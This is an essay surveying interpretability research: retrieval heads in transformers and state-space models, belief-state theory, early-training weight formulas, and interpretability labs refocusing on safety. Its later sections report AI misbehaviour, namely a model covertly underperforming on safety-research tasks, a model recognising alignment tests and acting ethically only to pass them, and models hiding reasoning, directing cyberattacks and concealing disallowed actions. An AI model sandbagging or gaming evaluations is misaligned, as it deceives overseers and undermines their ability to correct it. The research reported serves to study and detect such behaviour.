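To find these heads in Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, Bick and colleagues removed layers from the end until removing one more would have made the MMLU score collapse. This left 18 of the 32 layers. They then removed every head in the last two layers except one gather head and one aggregate head. The model still scored 66% on MMLU. It scored 24% without the gather head and 26% without the aggregate head, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The score on knowledge tests was about 39% in every case, so the heads weren't supplying the facts.

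The collapse is so complete partly because the pruned model has no later layers or neighbouring heads that could take over. Bick and colleagues tested the full model's recall from a list of 20 words, each paired with a number. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head. On MMLU, disabling ten retrieval heads in the full model reduced the score from 68% to 62%, and disabling twenty reduced it to 38%.

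The same two stages appeared in state-space models, which have no attention in the usual sense. Their computation can be rewritten as a table of weights on earlier tokens, which Bick and colleagues compared with a transformer's attention. The state-space weights were smoother and spread from the line breaks to neighbouring tokens, so these models needed more heads for the same job. The pruned Llama kept 98% of its MMLU score with one aggregate head. The pruned version of Llamba-8B, a state-space model trained to imitate Llama, needed two to keep 95%, and Falcon-Mamba-7B needed four to keep 86%.

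### Adding attention to a state-space model

If the weakness lies in a few heads, a few attention layers should fix it. Hybrid models combine state-space layers with a few attention layers. Zamba2-7B, for example, has about six state-space layers for each attention layer. When Bick and colleagues stopped nine of its attention heads from aggregating, its MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while its knowledge score stayed at about 70%. The intact state-space layers couldn't make up for the loss.

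They also tried adding attention to a finished model. They trained each layer of a state-space model separately to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama. The assembled model scored 64% on knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%. They then put Llama's original layers back one at a time. Most replacements made little difference or did harm, but restoring layer 17, which contains the aggregate heads, raised the MMLU score to 50%. Restoring a single head in that layer was enough to reach 44%.

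The comparison is well controlled because only the replaced part changed. It favours attention, though, because the other layers had learned to imitate layers built to work with an attention head. A state-space model trained from scratch might organise retrieval differently. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) used the finding to build a hybrid that kept only the 2% of attention heads that mattered most for retrieval, and it matched hybrids that kept 25–50% of their heads.

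Later studies of hybrids show that these models don't rely on attention alone. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) studied Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0, in which most layers have a fixed-size state and a few use softmax attention. The prompt contained a small dictionary, with entries such as "mango=wood", and a question about one word. Removing only the first fixed-state layer reduced accuracy to 5% or less, even with every attention layer intact.

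Zeng and colleagues also found that a group of fixed-state layers prepares the query that the attention layer uses. When they copied this group's output from the end of a prompt about one word into a prompt about another, Qwen3.5-9B gave the value for the first word 97–99% of the time. Removing the group would not have revealed this, because later layers compensated and accuracy on the main version of the task stayed at 100%.

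It is less clear whether a model can look something up in its fixed-size state. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) had hybrids read a passage, then reset either the stored attention keys and values or the fixed-size state before asking a question. It concludes that the state doesn't work as a memory the model can search. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, found an exception. Their questions took two steps, such as working out where a ball is from the facts that it belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden. Attention did most of the retrieval, but in four of seven hybrids, writing a different fact into the state after the last attention layer multiplied the odds of the corresponding answer by 1.3 to 2.7. Both results could be right, because multiplying odds of 1 to 20 by 2.7 still leaves an answer far from being the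 model's choice.

### When more than the architecture differs

Llama and Falcon-Mamba differ in their training data as well as their use of attention, and Falcon-Mamba has no feed-forward layers. Any of these differences could cause a gap in their scores, so the layer replacement and the disabled heads are more informative than the scores. Kale and colleagues had the same problem with their hybrids, which had been trained differently. They couldn't tell whether the ability to retrieve from the state came from architecture or training.

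Training matched models from scratch avoids this, but it is usually done only with small models or on artificial tasks. *Retrievit* (2026) compared transformers, state-space models and hybrids under controlled conditions and found that none was best overall. Hybrids needed less data than either of the others to learn to retrieve a sequence of tokens, and they handled longer inputs better. Transformers were better at retrieving by position than any model with state-space layers, including the hybrids.

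Even a matched comparison depends on the settings the models share. A learning rate chosen for one design may be poor for another. Qiu and colleagues mostly used settings tuned for the ungated model, so their comparison probably didn't favour the gate. In one pair of runs, raising the learning rate by 50% made the ungated model diverge but slightly improved the gated one. Training only at the lower rate would have shown the gate's effect on final loss but not on stability.

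## Theories that predict a mechanism before it is found

Most of the research so far started with something already found in a trained model and looked for its causes. Ran-Milo's theorem on attention sinks instead starts with a task and an architecture and derives something that any accurate network must contain. Several groups have attempted the same for richer structures. They work out on paper what a network ought to represent, or what its weights ought to be, then train one and look inside. The advantage is that such a prediction fails if the calculated shape doesn't appear in the activations, whereas someone who describes a circuit after finding it can adjust the description until it fits.

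### What an ideal predictor keeps track of

The main theory of this kind comes from computational mechanics, which physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. It treats text as the output of a process with hidden states. At each step, the process moves at random between states and produces a token, with probabilities that depend on the states. A predictor sees the tokens but not the states, so the best it can do is keep a probability for each state. This list of probabilities is its belief state.

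Mess3, a small process that appears in much of this work, has three states, labeled here as A, B and C after the token each one usually produces. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x and otherwise stays where it is. The resulting state produces its own token with probability α and each of the other two tokens with probability (1 − α)/2. If x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the process stays where it is 70% of the time, and state A produces token A 60% of the time and tokens B and C 20% of the time each.

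Bayes' rule gives the new belief η′ after a token z:

η′ = ηT⁽ᶻ⁾ / (ηT⁽ᶻ⁾1)

Here η is the old belief, and T⁽ᶻ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another and producing z. The 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Before any token arrives, each state has probability 1/3. After one A, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If a second A follows, we first allow for the chance that the process has moved, which lowers the probability of state A to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.48 and raises the others to 0.26. We then multiply by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the probabilities that each state produces an A, and get 0.288, 0.052 and 0.052. Dividing by their total gives 0.735, 0.133 and 0.133.

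A belief state often contains more than the next prediction needs. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" can work out that the random digit comes next. After "10", the observer can't tell which of the two digits was the random one. In both cases the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 25% chance of being 0 in the second. A predictor that stored only the 50/50 odds for the next digit would lose information it needs to predict the one after.

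Training on the next token rewards such distinctions because the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities. The total next-token loss on a text is therefore the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the whole text, and a model can reach the lowest possible average loss only if it gives every continuation the right probability.

This argument establishes what a model must be able to compute, but not necessarily what it must store. A recurrent network has to carry the belief forward because it can't access earlier tokens again, whereas a transformer can, so it could in principle compute at each position only what that position needs. Rofin and colleagues traced gradient routes through later losses and shared weights that give some reason to expect a transformer to store more, but this has to be checked in the trained model.

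### A fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states. A belief about the current state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs produced by different token sequences form a fractal because, roughly, each token shrinks the whole triangle into a smaller region towards one corner, and each later token shrinks the result again. They fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the three probabilities, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal.

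A map with so many inputs might fit a pattern to any data, so the researchers ran controls. A map fitted on 20% of the sequences still placed the other 80% correctly. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also sharpened gradually during training.

A second process tested the claim about the future. It produces two random bits and then their exclusive-or, and many of its 36 belief states lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the transformer's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but not distances between next-token predictions (0.31). The transformer had therefore kept distinctions that made no difference to the next-token prediction. These were spread across its layers and weren't all present in the last one, which is reasonable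 because the last layer only has to predict the next token.

Decoding a belief from a model doesn't prove that training put it there. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on processes with four states and six tokens, and decoded beliefs from both these models and untrained copies. In the version where tokens were most informative, the decoding error was 0.029 for trained models and 0.032 for untrained ones. A decoder that saw only the last four tokens did slightly better than either. Like the random networks that Heap and colleagues studied, the untrained copies pass along their input, and a linear map can reconstruct the belief when a few recent tokens nearly determine it. This doesn't overturn the Mess3 result, where the fit improved with training, but it shows that such experiments need an untrained network for comparison.

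Interventions give better evidence. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (November 2026) changed the original Mess3 network's activations along the directions that ordinary linear regression had picked out. The regression decoded beliefs almost perfectly, but these changes barely affected the output. Penalising large weights in the regression made the decoding worse, but the new directions steered the output almost exactly as a change of belief should. The error fell from 0.214 to 0.002, about the same as for directions chosen directly for their effect on the output.

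The reason lies in the weight that a regression gives to each independent direction of variation in the activations:

weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + penalty)

If one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the belief, and another has a variance of only 0.00001 and a covariance of 0.0001, regression without a penalty gives them weights of 0.5 and 10. The direction that hardly varies gets far more weight. With a penalty of 0.1, the weights are 0.45 and 0.001. The well-known picture of the fractal came from regression without a penalty, so it was a poor guide to the directions the network relies on. But the network does have a belief state that affects its predictions, which supports the theory more strongly than the picture did.

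### Adding instead of updating

Bayes' rule is recursive, since one needs the first belief to calculate the second. An attention layer has no such chain of steps. It handles all positions at once and adds up what it copies from earlier tokens. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what a single layer could do under this restriction. What a head copies from a token depends on that token and not on the ones in between. They therefore propose that the layer treats each token as a separate piece of evidence about the current state:

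constrained belief = P(S_d) + Σₛ [P(S_d | zₛ) − P(S_d)]

S_d is the hidden state at the current position d, and zₛ is the token at position s. P(S_d) is the belief without any context, which is 1/3 for each state. Each bracket is the correction that one token would justify if it were the only token seen.

In the example with x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, an A that has just arrived raises the probability of state A from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. An older A matters less because the process may have changed state since. If state A has probability p before a step, it has probability 0.7p + 0.15(1 − p) = 0.15 + 0.55p afterwards. Each step therefore multiplies any gap from 1/3 by 0.55, or by 1 − 3x in general.

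| How many steps back the A occurred | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative influence (0.55ⁿ) | 1 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Correction to the probability of state A | +0.267 | +0.147 | +0.081 | +0.044 |

In one-layer transformers trained on this process, attention fell with distance at close to the predicted rate, almost regardless of which tokens the text contained. The vectors that the head copied formed three clusters, one for each token, pointing to the corners of a triangle.

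The equations also tie the amount of attention to the length of the copied vectors. The second position can attend to only two tokens, so the first token gets an unusually large share of its attention. The vector copied from the first token therefore has to be shorter than the others to keep that token's influence at the right level, and it was. The only clear mismatch was in the size of the first two embedding vectors.

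How much of this counts as prediction is debatable. Piotrowski and colleagues noticed the rate of decay in trained networks and then assumed that attention carries out the constrained update. The more detailed relations followed from that assumption and could have turned out to be wrong.

When x is above 1/3, the factor is negative. At x = 0.45, it is −0.35, so the influences are 1, −0.35, 0.12 and −0.04. The factor is negative because this process leaves its current state 90% of the time, so an A one step back is evidence against state A now. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce this pattern. Transformers with one head learned an incomplete version of the belief states and predicted less well, while those with two learned the full pattern. Their two heads copied vectors pointing in opposite directions, one for even distances and the other for odd ones.

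The sum that attention computes still differs from the correct belief. After two A's, it gives state A a probability of 0.747, while Bayes' rule gives 0.735. After a long run of A's, it approaches 0.926, while the correct value levels off at 0.818, because the sum counts every A as entirely new evidence. If α is 0.85, the sum after three A's is 1.29, which is too large to be a probability.

The feed-forward layer corrects the first, distorted fractal by bending it into the right one. The activations before this layer closely matched the constrained equation for α between 0.2 and 0.6, but deviated more the further α was outside that range. The activations after the layer matched the true beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues have no equation for the bending and leave open why gradient descent finds this solution.

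### What the theory of optimal prediction leaves open

More training does not always bring a transformer closer to the exact Bayesian beliefs, as it should if training converged on them. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps each, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. The error in the decoded beliefs fell smoothly, along with the loss. But in one run of 100 million steps, the error eventually rose and then began to level off. A transformer of limited size can't represent the exact beliefs, so Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the activations settle into a nearby arrangement that the network can represent, and pass closest to the exact beliefs before they reach it. The study only measured belief error alongside loss, so it does not show whether better beliefs caused the better predictions.

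The theory also does not cover inputs that never occur in training, where a wrong prediction does not increase the training loss. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, studied this with 45 transformers of 4,051 weights each. Their data came in groups of three tokens, one standing for a cause and two for its effects, in random order. For one family of tokens, the models were never trained to predict the cause after seeing both effects.

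If each effect agrees with the cause 80% of the time, one effect gives log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in favour of the matching cause. Two effects that agree should give 2.77, or a probability of 94%. For the family with the missing training, the models favoured the right cause, but with a probability below 94%.

After attention, a single direction in the networks' activations represents only the balance of the evidence, which favours one value of the cause, the other, or neither. The number of effects matters later, when the last normalisation step amplifies the signal more if both effects have appeared. When Mohammadpour and Franke shifted the activations along this direction, the predictions for the cause and for the effect still to come changed together, in the proportion that Bayes' rule requires. The networks were therefore doing something quite close to Bayesian inference, but nobody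 would derive this mechanism from Bayes' rule alone, and finding it required examining the networks' internals.

### Separate beliefs for separate parts

Text depends on many hidden variables, such as its subject, its tense and who is speaking, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Five variables with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A joint belief assigns a probability to each combination, which takes 242 numbers because the probabilities sum to 1. Tracking each variable separately takes two numbers per variable, or 10 in total. This loses nothing as long as each token gives separate information about each variable.

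Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer tracks independent processes separately or jointly. They ran five small processes in parallel and combined their outputs into one of 432 tokens, so that no token showed it had five parts. Covering 95% of the variation in the activations should take 10 dimensions if the model tracks the processes separately and 135 if it tracks them jointly. The trained model needed 11. Each process also had its own subspace, nearly at right angles to the others. Models with 480 dimensions gave similar results, so lack of room doesn't explain the finding.

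They then replaced some tokens with random ones to make the solution that tracks each process separately inaccurate. Each token now gives real information about all five processes or about none of them. Because a reader can't tell which tokens are genuine, its beliefs about the processes become correlated, and five separate beliefs can't express that correlation. The models still collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred steps at every noise level. They stayed near 10 with 20% random tokens, but with more noise they later expanded into further dimensions and recovered the lost information.

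Shai and colleagues take this as evidence of a built-in preference for splitting the world into parts. Signal strength may also explain it, since the separate beliefs presumably account for most of what is predictable, and gradient descent tends to learn first whatever lowers the loss most, as it does with word frequencies. Recurrent networks showed a similar tendency, though less consistently, so attention can't be the whole reason.

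If large models do the same, researchers could study one subspace at a time, but they might need to change their tools. Within each subspace, similar predictions lie close together and the angles between them are meaningful. Sparse autoencoders are used to find separate directions, and might split this arrangement into pieces.

### Calculating the first weights from word counts

A second approach starts from the gradient and makes no assumption about hidden states. Just after training begins, the weights are close to zero and the gradient has a simple approximate form. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, used this to derive formulas for the weights of a transformer that has attention layers but no feed-forward layers. After s steps with learning rate η, they are approximately

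output weights ≈ sη · B

value weights ≈ ½s(s − 1)η² · ΦᵀBᵀ

The table B records how much more often one word directly follows another than it would if all words were equally likely to come next. The table Φ records which words tend to appear anywhere before a given word in the text. In a collection of children's stories, B links "red" to "ball" and "truck", and Φ links "fish" to "pond". The weights that determine where a head attends combine the two tables and grow roughly as (sη)⁴.

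These powers imply an order of learning. With η = 0.005 and s = 5, the multipliers are 0.025 for the output weights, 0.00025 for the value weights and about 0.00000002 for the attention weights. The model should therefore first learn which word follows which, as Chang and Bergen had observed. Attention should come last. The value weights affect predictions only through the output weights, so they get almost no gradient until the output weights have grown, and the attention weights get almost none until both have grown. Singh and colleagues' product of three numbers was slow to start for much the same reason.

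To test the formulas, Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on the stories with this learning rate. Their theorem guarantees its error bounds for only about five steps under such settings, but the formulas matched the learned weights for far longer. Over 100 passes through the data, the cosine similarity between the calculated and learned weights never fell below 0.998 (1 means they point in exactly the same direction). With a learning rate ten times as high, the similarity was still above 0.7 after 100 passes, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

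The researchers also tested the formulas on Pythia-1.4B, which has feed-forward layers and was trained on ordinary text. They couldn't compare its weights with the formulas directly, so they compared the associations between tokens. These closely matched the formulas at first in nearly every layer, but began to drift away within the first 512 training steps, starting with the earlier layers.

That is before most of the features that Ge and colleagues tracked had begun to form. The formulas also give every layer the same weights, but an induction head needs two layers that do different things, so the formulas must stop being accurate before such a head can develop. They provide a calculated starting point, but nobody has yet extended the calculation to the mechanisms that develop from it.

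### From toy processes to English

Testing the belief-state theory on real text is difficult because nobody knows the hidden process that generates English text.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) got around this by adding a hidden variable to otherwise ordinary text. While Gemma-2-2B wrote, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated feature directions, arranged in an imaginary ring. At each token there was a 5% chance of switching to one of the two neighbouring directions. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million weights on the text alone.

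The best linear map from the new model's activations accounted for about half the variation in the beliefs of an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process (R² = 0.49). The map picked the right one of eight directions 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. But a control model trained on text where the direction could switch to any of the other seven reached an R² of 0.41. Most of the result therefore comes from recognising each direction's effect on the text, and only the remaining 0.08 suggests that the model had learned how the variable moves between directions.

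A second test distinguished the models better. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each of the eight directions, using only tokens from before the first switch so that traces of a previous direction couldn't interfere. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight points in a ring, the true order fitted these averages best. In the control models, the true order's fit was unremarkable. Jerpelea ran no interventions, so it isn't known whether the model uses the ring.

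Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B, whose training text had no deliberately planted structure, for groups of features that might form a belief triangle, and found thirteen promising groups. A real belief is a mixture, so the position within the triangle should predict the next token better than the group's best single feature does. Five of the thirteen passed this test in at least one part of the triangle, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

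One of the five groups seemed to represent grammatical person, and pushing the activations towards one of its corners changed the text as expected more often than for any other group. But its score was 0.42, and a random group reached 0.36. It also passed the prediction test only near the corners, whereas a mixture should matter most in the middle. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. Researchers can't check whether the positions are probabilities without knowing the true hidden states.

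### The case for a general theory

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* makes the broadest claim about such work. Simon and colleagues believe that a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is taking shape. They compare it to physics, and the study of circuits to biology. The theory would mostly describe overall quantities, such as the loss or the typical size of the activations, and derive them from the training set-up.

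The most practical example is the learning rate, whose best value usually changes as networks get wider. Theorists worked out how the learning rate and starting weights must scale with width for features to keep developing even in an infinitely wide network. The resulting rule lets developers tune a small model and use nearly the same settings for a large one. The theory doesn't fully explain why the rule works so well at ordinary widths.

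Researchers have sought such a theory for decades without success, but Simon and colleagues argue that the phenomena most in need of explanation appeared only recently and that experiments are now fast and cheap. They answer the complaint that large language models are too complicated by arguing that partial theories can be useful long before a complete one exists, as the learning-rate rule shows. That answer is fair for engineering but less reassuring for someone who wants to know how a model recalls a fact. Simon and colleagues accept that a theory at this level can't by itself answer questions about meaning. It would be useful for testing assumptions that circuit researchers take for granted, for example that features are directions or that a mechanism sits in a few identifiable components.

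Simon and colleagues give two replies to people who doubt that the work is worth doing because they expect AI to understand itself before we do. They think it more likely that people and AI systems will make the breakthroughs together, and they point out that people who want to oversee AI will need a theory they can follow, whoever discovers it.

The objection that applies most to belief states is that the field really needs a theory of data. Shai and colleagues could calculate the fractal only because they had chosen the process that generated the text. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is necessary and include it in their programme. They are somewhat encouraged that networks with different architectures and training data often develop similar representations, which may reflect structure in the data itself. But how similar the representations look depends on the measure used,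 and Simon and colleagues still list a theory that captures natural data among the open problems they expect the field to solve within the next decade.

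## Finding causes in the largest deployed models

Many of the experiments so far depended on runs that were easy to repeat. Singh and colleagues could test a clamp on a laptop in minutes, and Farrugia-Roberts could train a small transformer 16 times. Large commercial models cost far too much to train repeatedly, so anyone trying to explain such a model's behavior has to work mostly from what a single training run produced.

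### What gets harder with size

By a common rule of thumb, training takes roughly six operations per weight per token. A full run of Pythia-160M then takes about 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations. A model with 7 billion weights trained on 4 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²³, nearly 600 times as many. Comparing two conditions with three seeds each would need six runs of that size.

Chen and colleagues studied which training text gives rise to induction heads. To save computation, they retrained models only over the period in which the heads formed, sometimes starting from Pythia's public checkpoints. Fully retraining the OLMo-2 models, which have up to 7 billion weights, would still have taken too much computation, so for those models they only estimated which text was influential. The computation needed for these estimates grew more slowly than the number of weights, whereas the computation needed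 for retraining grows at least in proportion to it. As models get larger, identifying possibly influential text therefore takes less computation relative to testing it by retraining. The testing is still needed, because estimates of this kind did no better than guessing in one of Ilyas and Engstrom's experiments on Gemma-2B.

OLMo-2 and Pythia also have public training data and checkpoints, which companies generally don't publish for their most capable models. Outside researchers can vary the prompt and read the answers, but they can't search for the text that led to a behaviour or find out when it first appeared, so only the developer can test most claims about where the behaviour came from.

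Large models also go through several stages of training, and causes in different stages can interact. Suppose an unwanted behaviour occurs in 20% of conversations. The rate drops to 3% if the developer retrains the model without certain documents, to 2% if it removes certain reinforcement learning tasks instead, and to 2% if it removes both. A researcher who studied only one of these stages would attribute nearly all of the behaviour to that stage, although the 20% rate depends on both the documents and the tasks.

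Reinforcement learning has no fixed collection of text to search for the source of a capability, because the model writes the answers it learns from. Deleting an early task changes the weights, and therefore what the model writes on every later task, whereas deleting a document from the main training set leaves the other documents unchanged. Developers can still measure the total effect of a task by rerunning the training without it.

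Studying the finished model gets harder too. An attribution graph covers one predicted token in one prompt, while a model working as an agent may write tens of thousands of tokens and run several programs before the behavior that needs explaining. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists this added complexity as one reason near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach. Another is self-repair, in which other components compensate for one that a researcher has removed, as the backup heads in GPT-2 did.

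### From a training stage to a cause

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, OpenAI investigated why its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on coding tasks presented as safety research. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in these tasks, compared with about 16% in matched tasks presented as research into capabilities. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

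Because the tasks were matched, the framing probably caused the difference in the finished model's results. It is harder to say why training produced a model that responds to the framing, because reinforcement learning combines a set of tasks, a way of scoring answers, and everything the model wrote during training. One hypothetical explanation is that the scoring rewarded a habit of giving up on certain kinds of work. Another is that the model became better at recognising what its work was for, so an attitude from earlier training began to affect the results. In that case, the gap would grow during reinforcement learning even though it came partly from an earlier stage.

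To test the first explanation, a developer could return to a checkpoint from before the gap grew and repeat the stage with different scoring, but chance variation might obscure the effect. With 500 independent items under each framing, the gap has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the new scoring halved the gap from 6 points to 3, that 3-point change would itself have a standard error of about 3 points. Using more items would reduce this error, but not the variation between training runs.

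It is hard to find published cases in which a developer traced a deployed model's behaviour to particular training data and then confirmed the source by retraining. Coalson and colleagues came close with toxic language, but their model was small, with 160 million weights. Researchers more often test their methods on faults they planted themselves, because then they know the right answer. In one such experiment, described by Nanda and colleagues, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal through further training and asked other researchers to discover it.

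*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in models given extra training to plant a behaviour with the same neuron in the original model. Shone and Dunlap used the differences to find the neurons behind the planted behaviour and to build auditing methods that detect it from the weights. These methods recover what the extra training taught. Finding the responsible examples among trillions of tokens is a further step and probably a harder one, because a fault planted by a short final round of training may leave a clearer trace than one that developed over a long run.

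### Two laboratories change course

In a December 2025 post, Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why the team had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. The team now chooses problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for the eventual goal.

One reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which the team had spent much of 2024 working on. Part of that work went into reducing reconstruction error, which the team came to think was a poor guide to what autoencoders were good for. Practical tests were more informative. For instance, the team had predicted that a classifier built on a few autoencoder features would generalize better to unfamiliar kinds of text, but this was mostly false. Nanda and colleagues still recommend autoencoders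 for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

The other reason was that models had begun to do things that urgently needed explaining. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers can do useful work with a very incomplete understanding of a model.

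Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, first author of the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, explains that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

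Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and this may become less reliable as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Models have also directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, so somebody has to investigate these incidents and explain them to the public.

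Lindsey calls this root-cause analysis, a term that can cover both how a model works and how it came to work that way. The investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the situation drove its decision. Researchers can study these questions in the finished model. To prevent the same behavior in the next model, they may also need to know what in training led to it. Lindsey lists anticipating how training will shape future models as one of the needs interpretability should serve.

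### The case for complete understanding

Researchers can study how training causes a model's capabilities without completely reverse-engineering the model. For instance, they showed that repetitive text makes induction heads form sooner, and they didn't need to understand the rest of the model to do so. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the ambitious aim of complete understanding and the study of how models learn as separate research orientations.

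There is also a case for the older aim. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that developers can discover a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) only by trying it. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and determine what dangerous knowledge it has. Partial understanding wouldn't be enough to block every jailbreak, because the unexamined part of the model might allow another one.

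A reader commenting on the DeepMind post objects to the demand for near-term results, arguing that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what mechanics and evolution would change, least of all before they had the theories. This is a fair point about individual discoveries, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of many unproven research programmes to fund.

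*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to this scoring. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, and if researchers then compare the results with those of simpler methods that only use outputs, they will keep the methods that score well, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. One of its examples is the natural language autoencoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions helped audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, including cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

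The critic objects that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a description, and that the describing model can hallucinate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so they checked their findings with independent methods. That seems a reasonable answer for an audit, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know how the model computes what the description reports.

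The Sonnet 4.5 example supports both camps. Subtracting the vector partly repaired the test, which was the immediate need. It didn't explain why this model was so much better than its predecessors at recognising tests, so it gave the developers little help in preventing the same problem in the next model. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that the ambitious approach could work with more time and investment. They want people to judge it by its results on practical tasks, but its defenders dispute that standard.

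### The dispute over legible neurons

The essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, argues that researchers gave up on complete understanding because they misread early evidence, some of which he had helped to produce. Individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and superposition seemed to explain why, so researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

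Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. One of its neurons responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape found in both. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer had been interpretable. When Cammarata trained versions with later architectural improvements, without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If this is right, the original neurons seemed to combine unrelated things largely because of the architecture. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular types, but didn't combine unrelated things either.

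Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models, tools and standards, so they don't measure how much neurons have changed. Cammarata also warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations are included.

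He attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new uses from its old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these uses were unrelated, but its training history shows how each led to the next.

According to *Media Monitor*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Cammarata himself calls it a working hypothesis. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

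Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right because they measure different things. A label such as "responds to the Titanic" describes when a neuron is active. To explain an answer, researchers also need to know what the neuron adds to the residual stream and how thousands of other neurons use or counteract that contribution.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to a model's output, then switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the same contribution for inputs that have little in common. It promotes the name "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once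 about 1% of the time or less.

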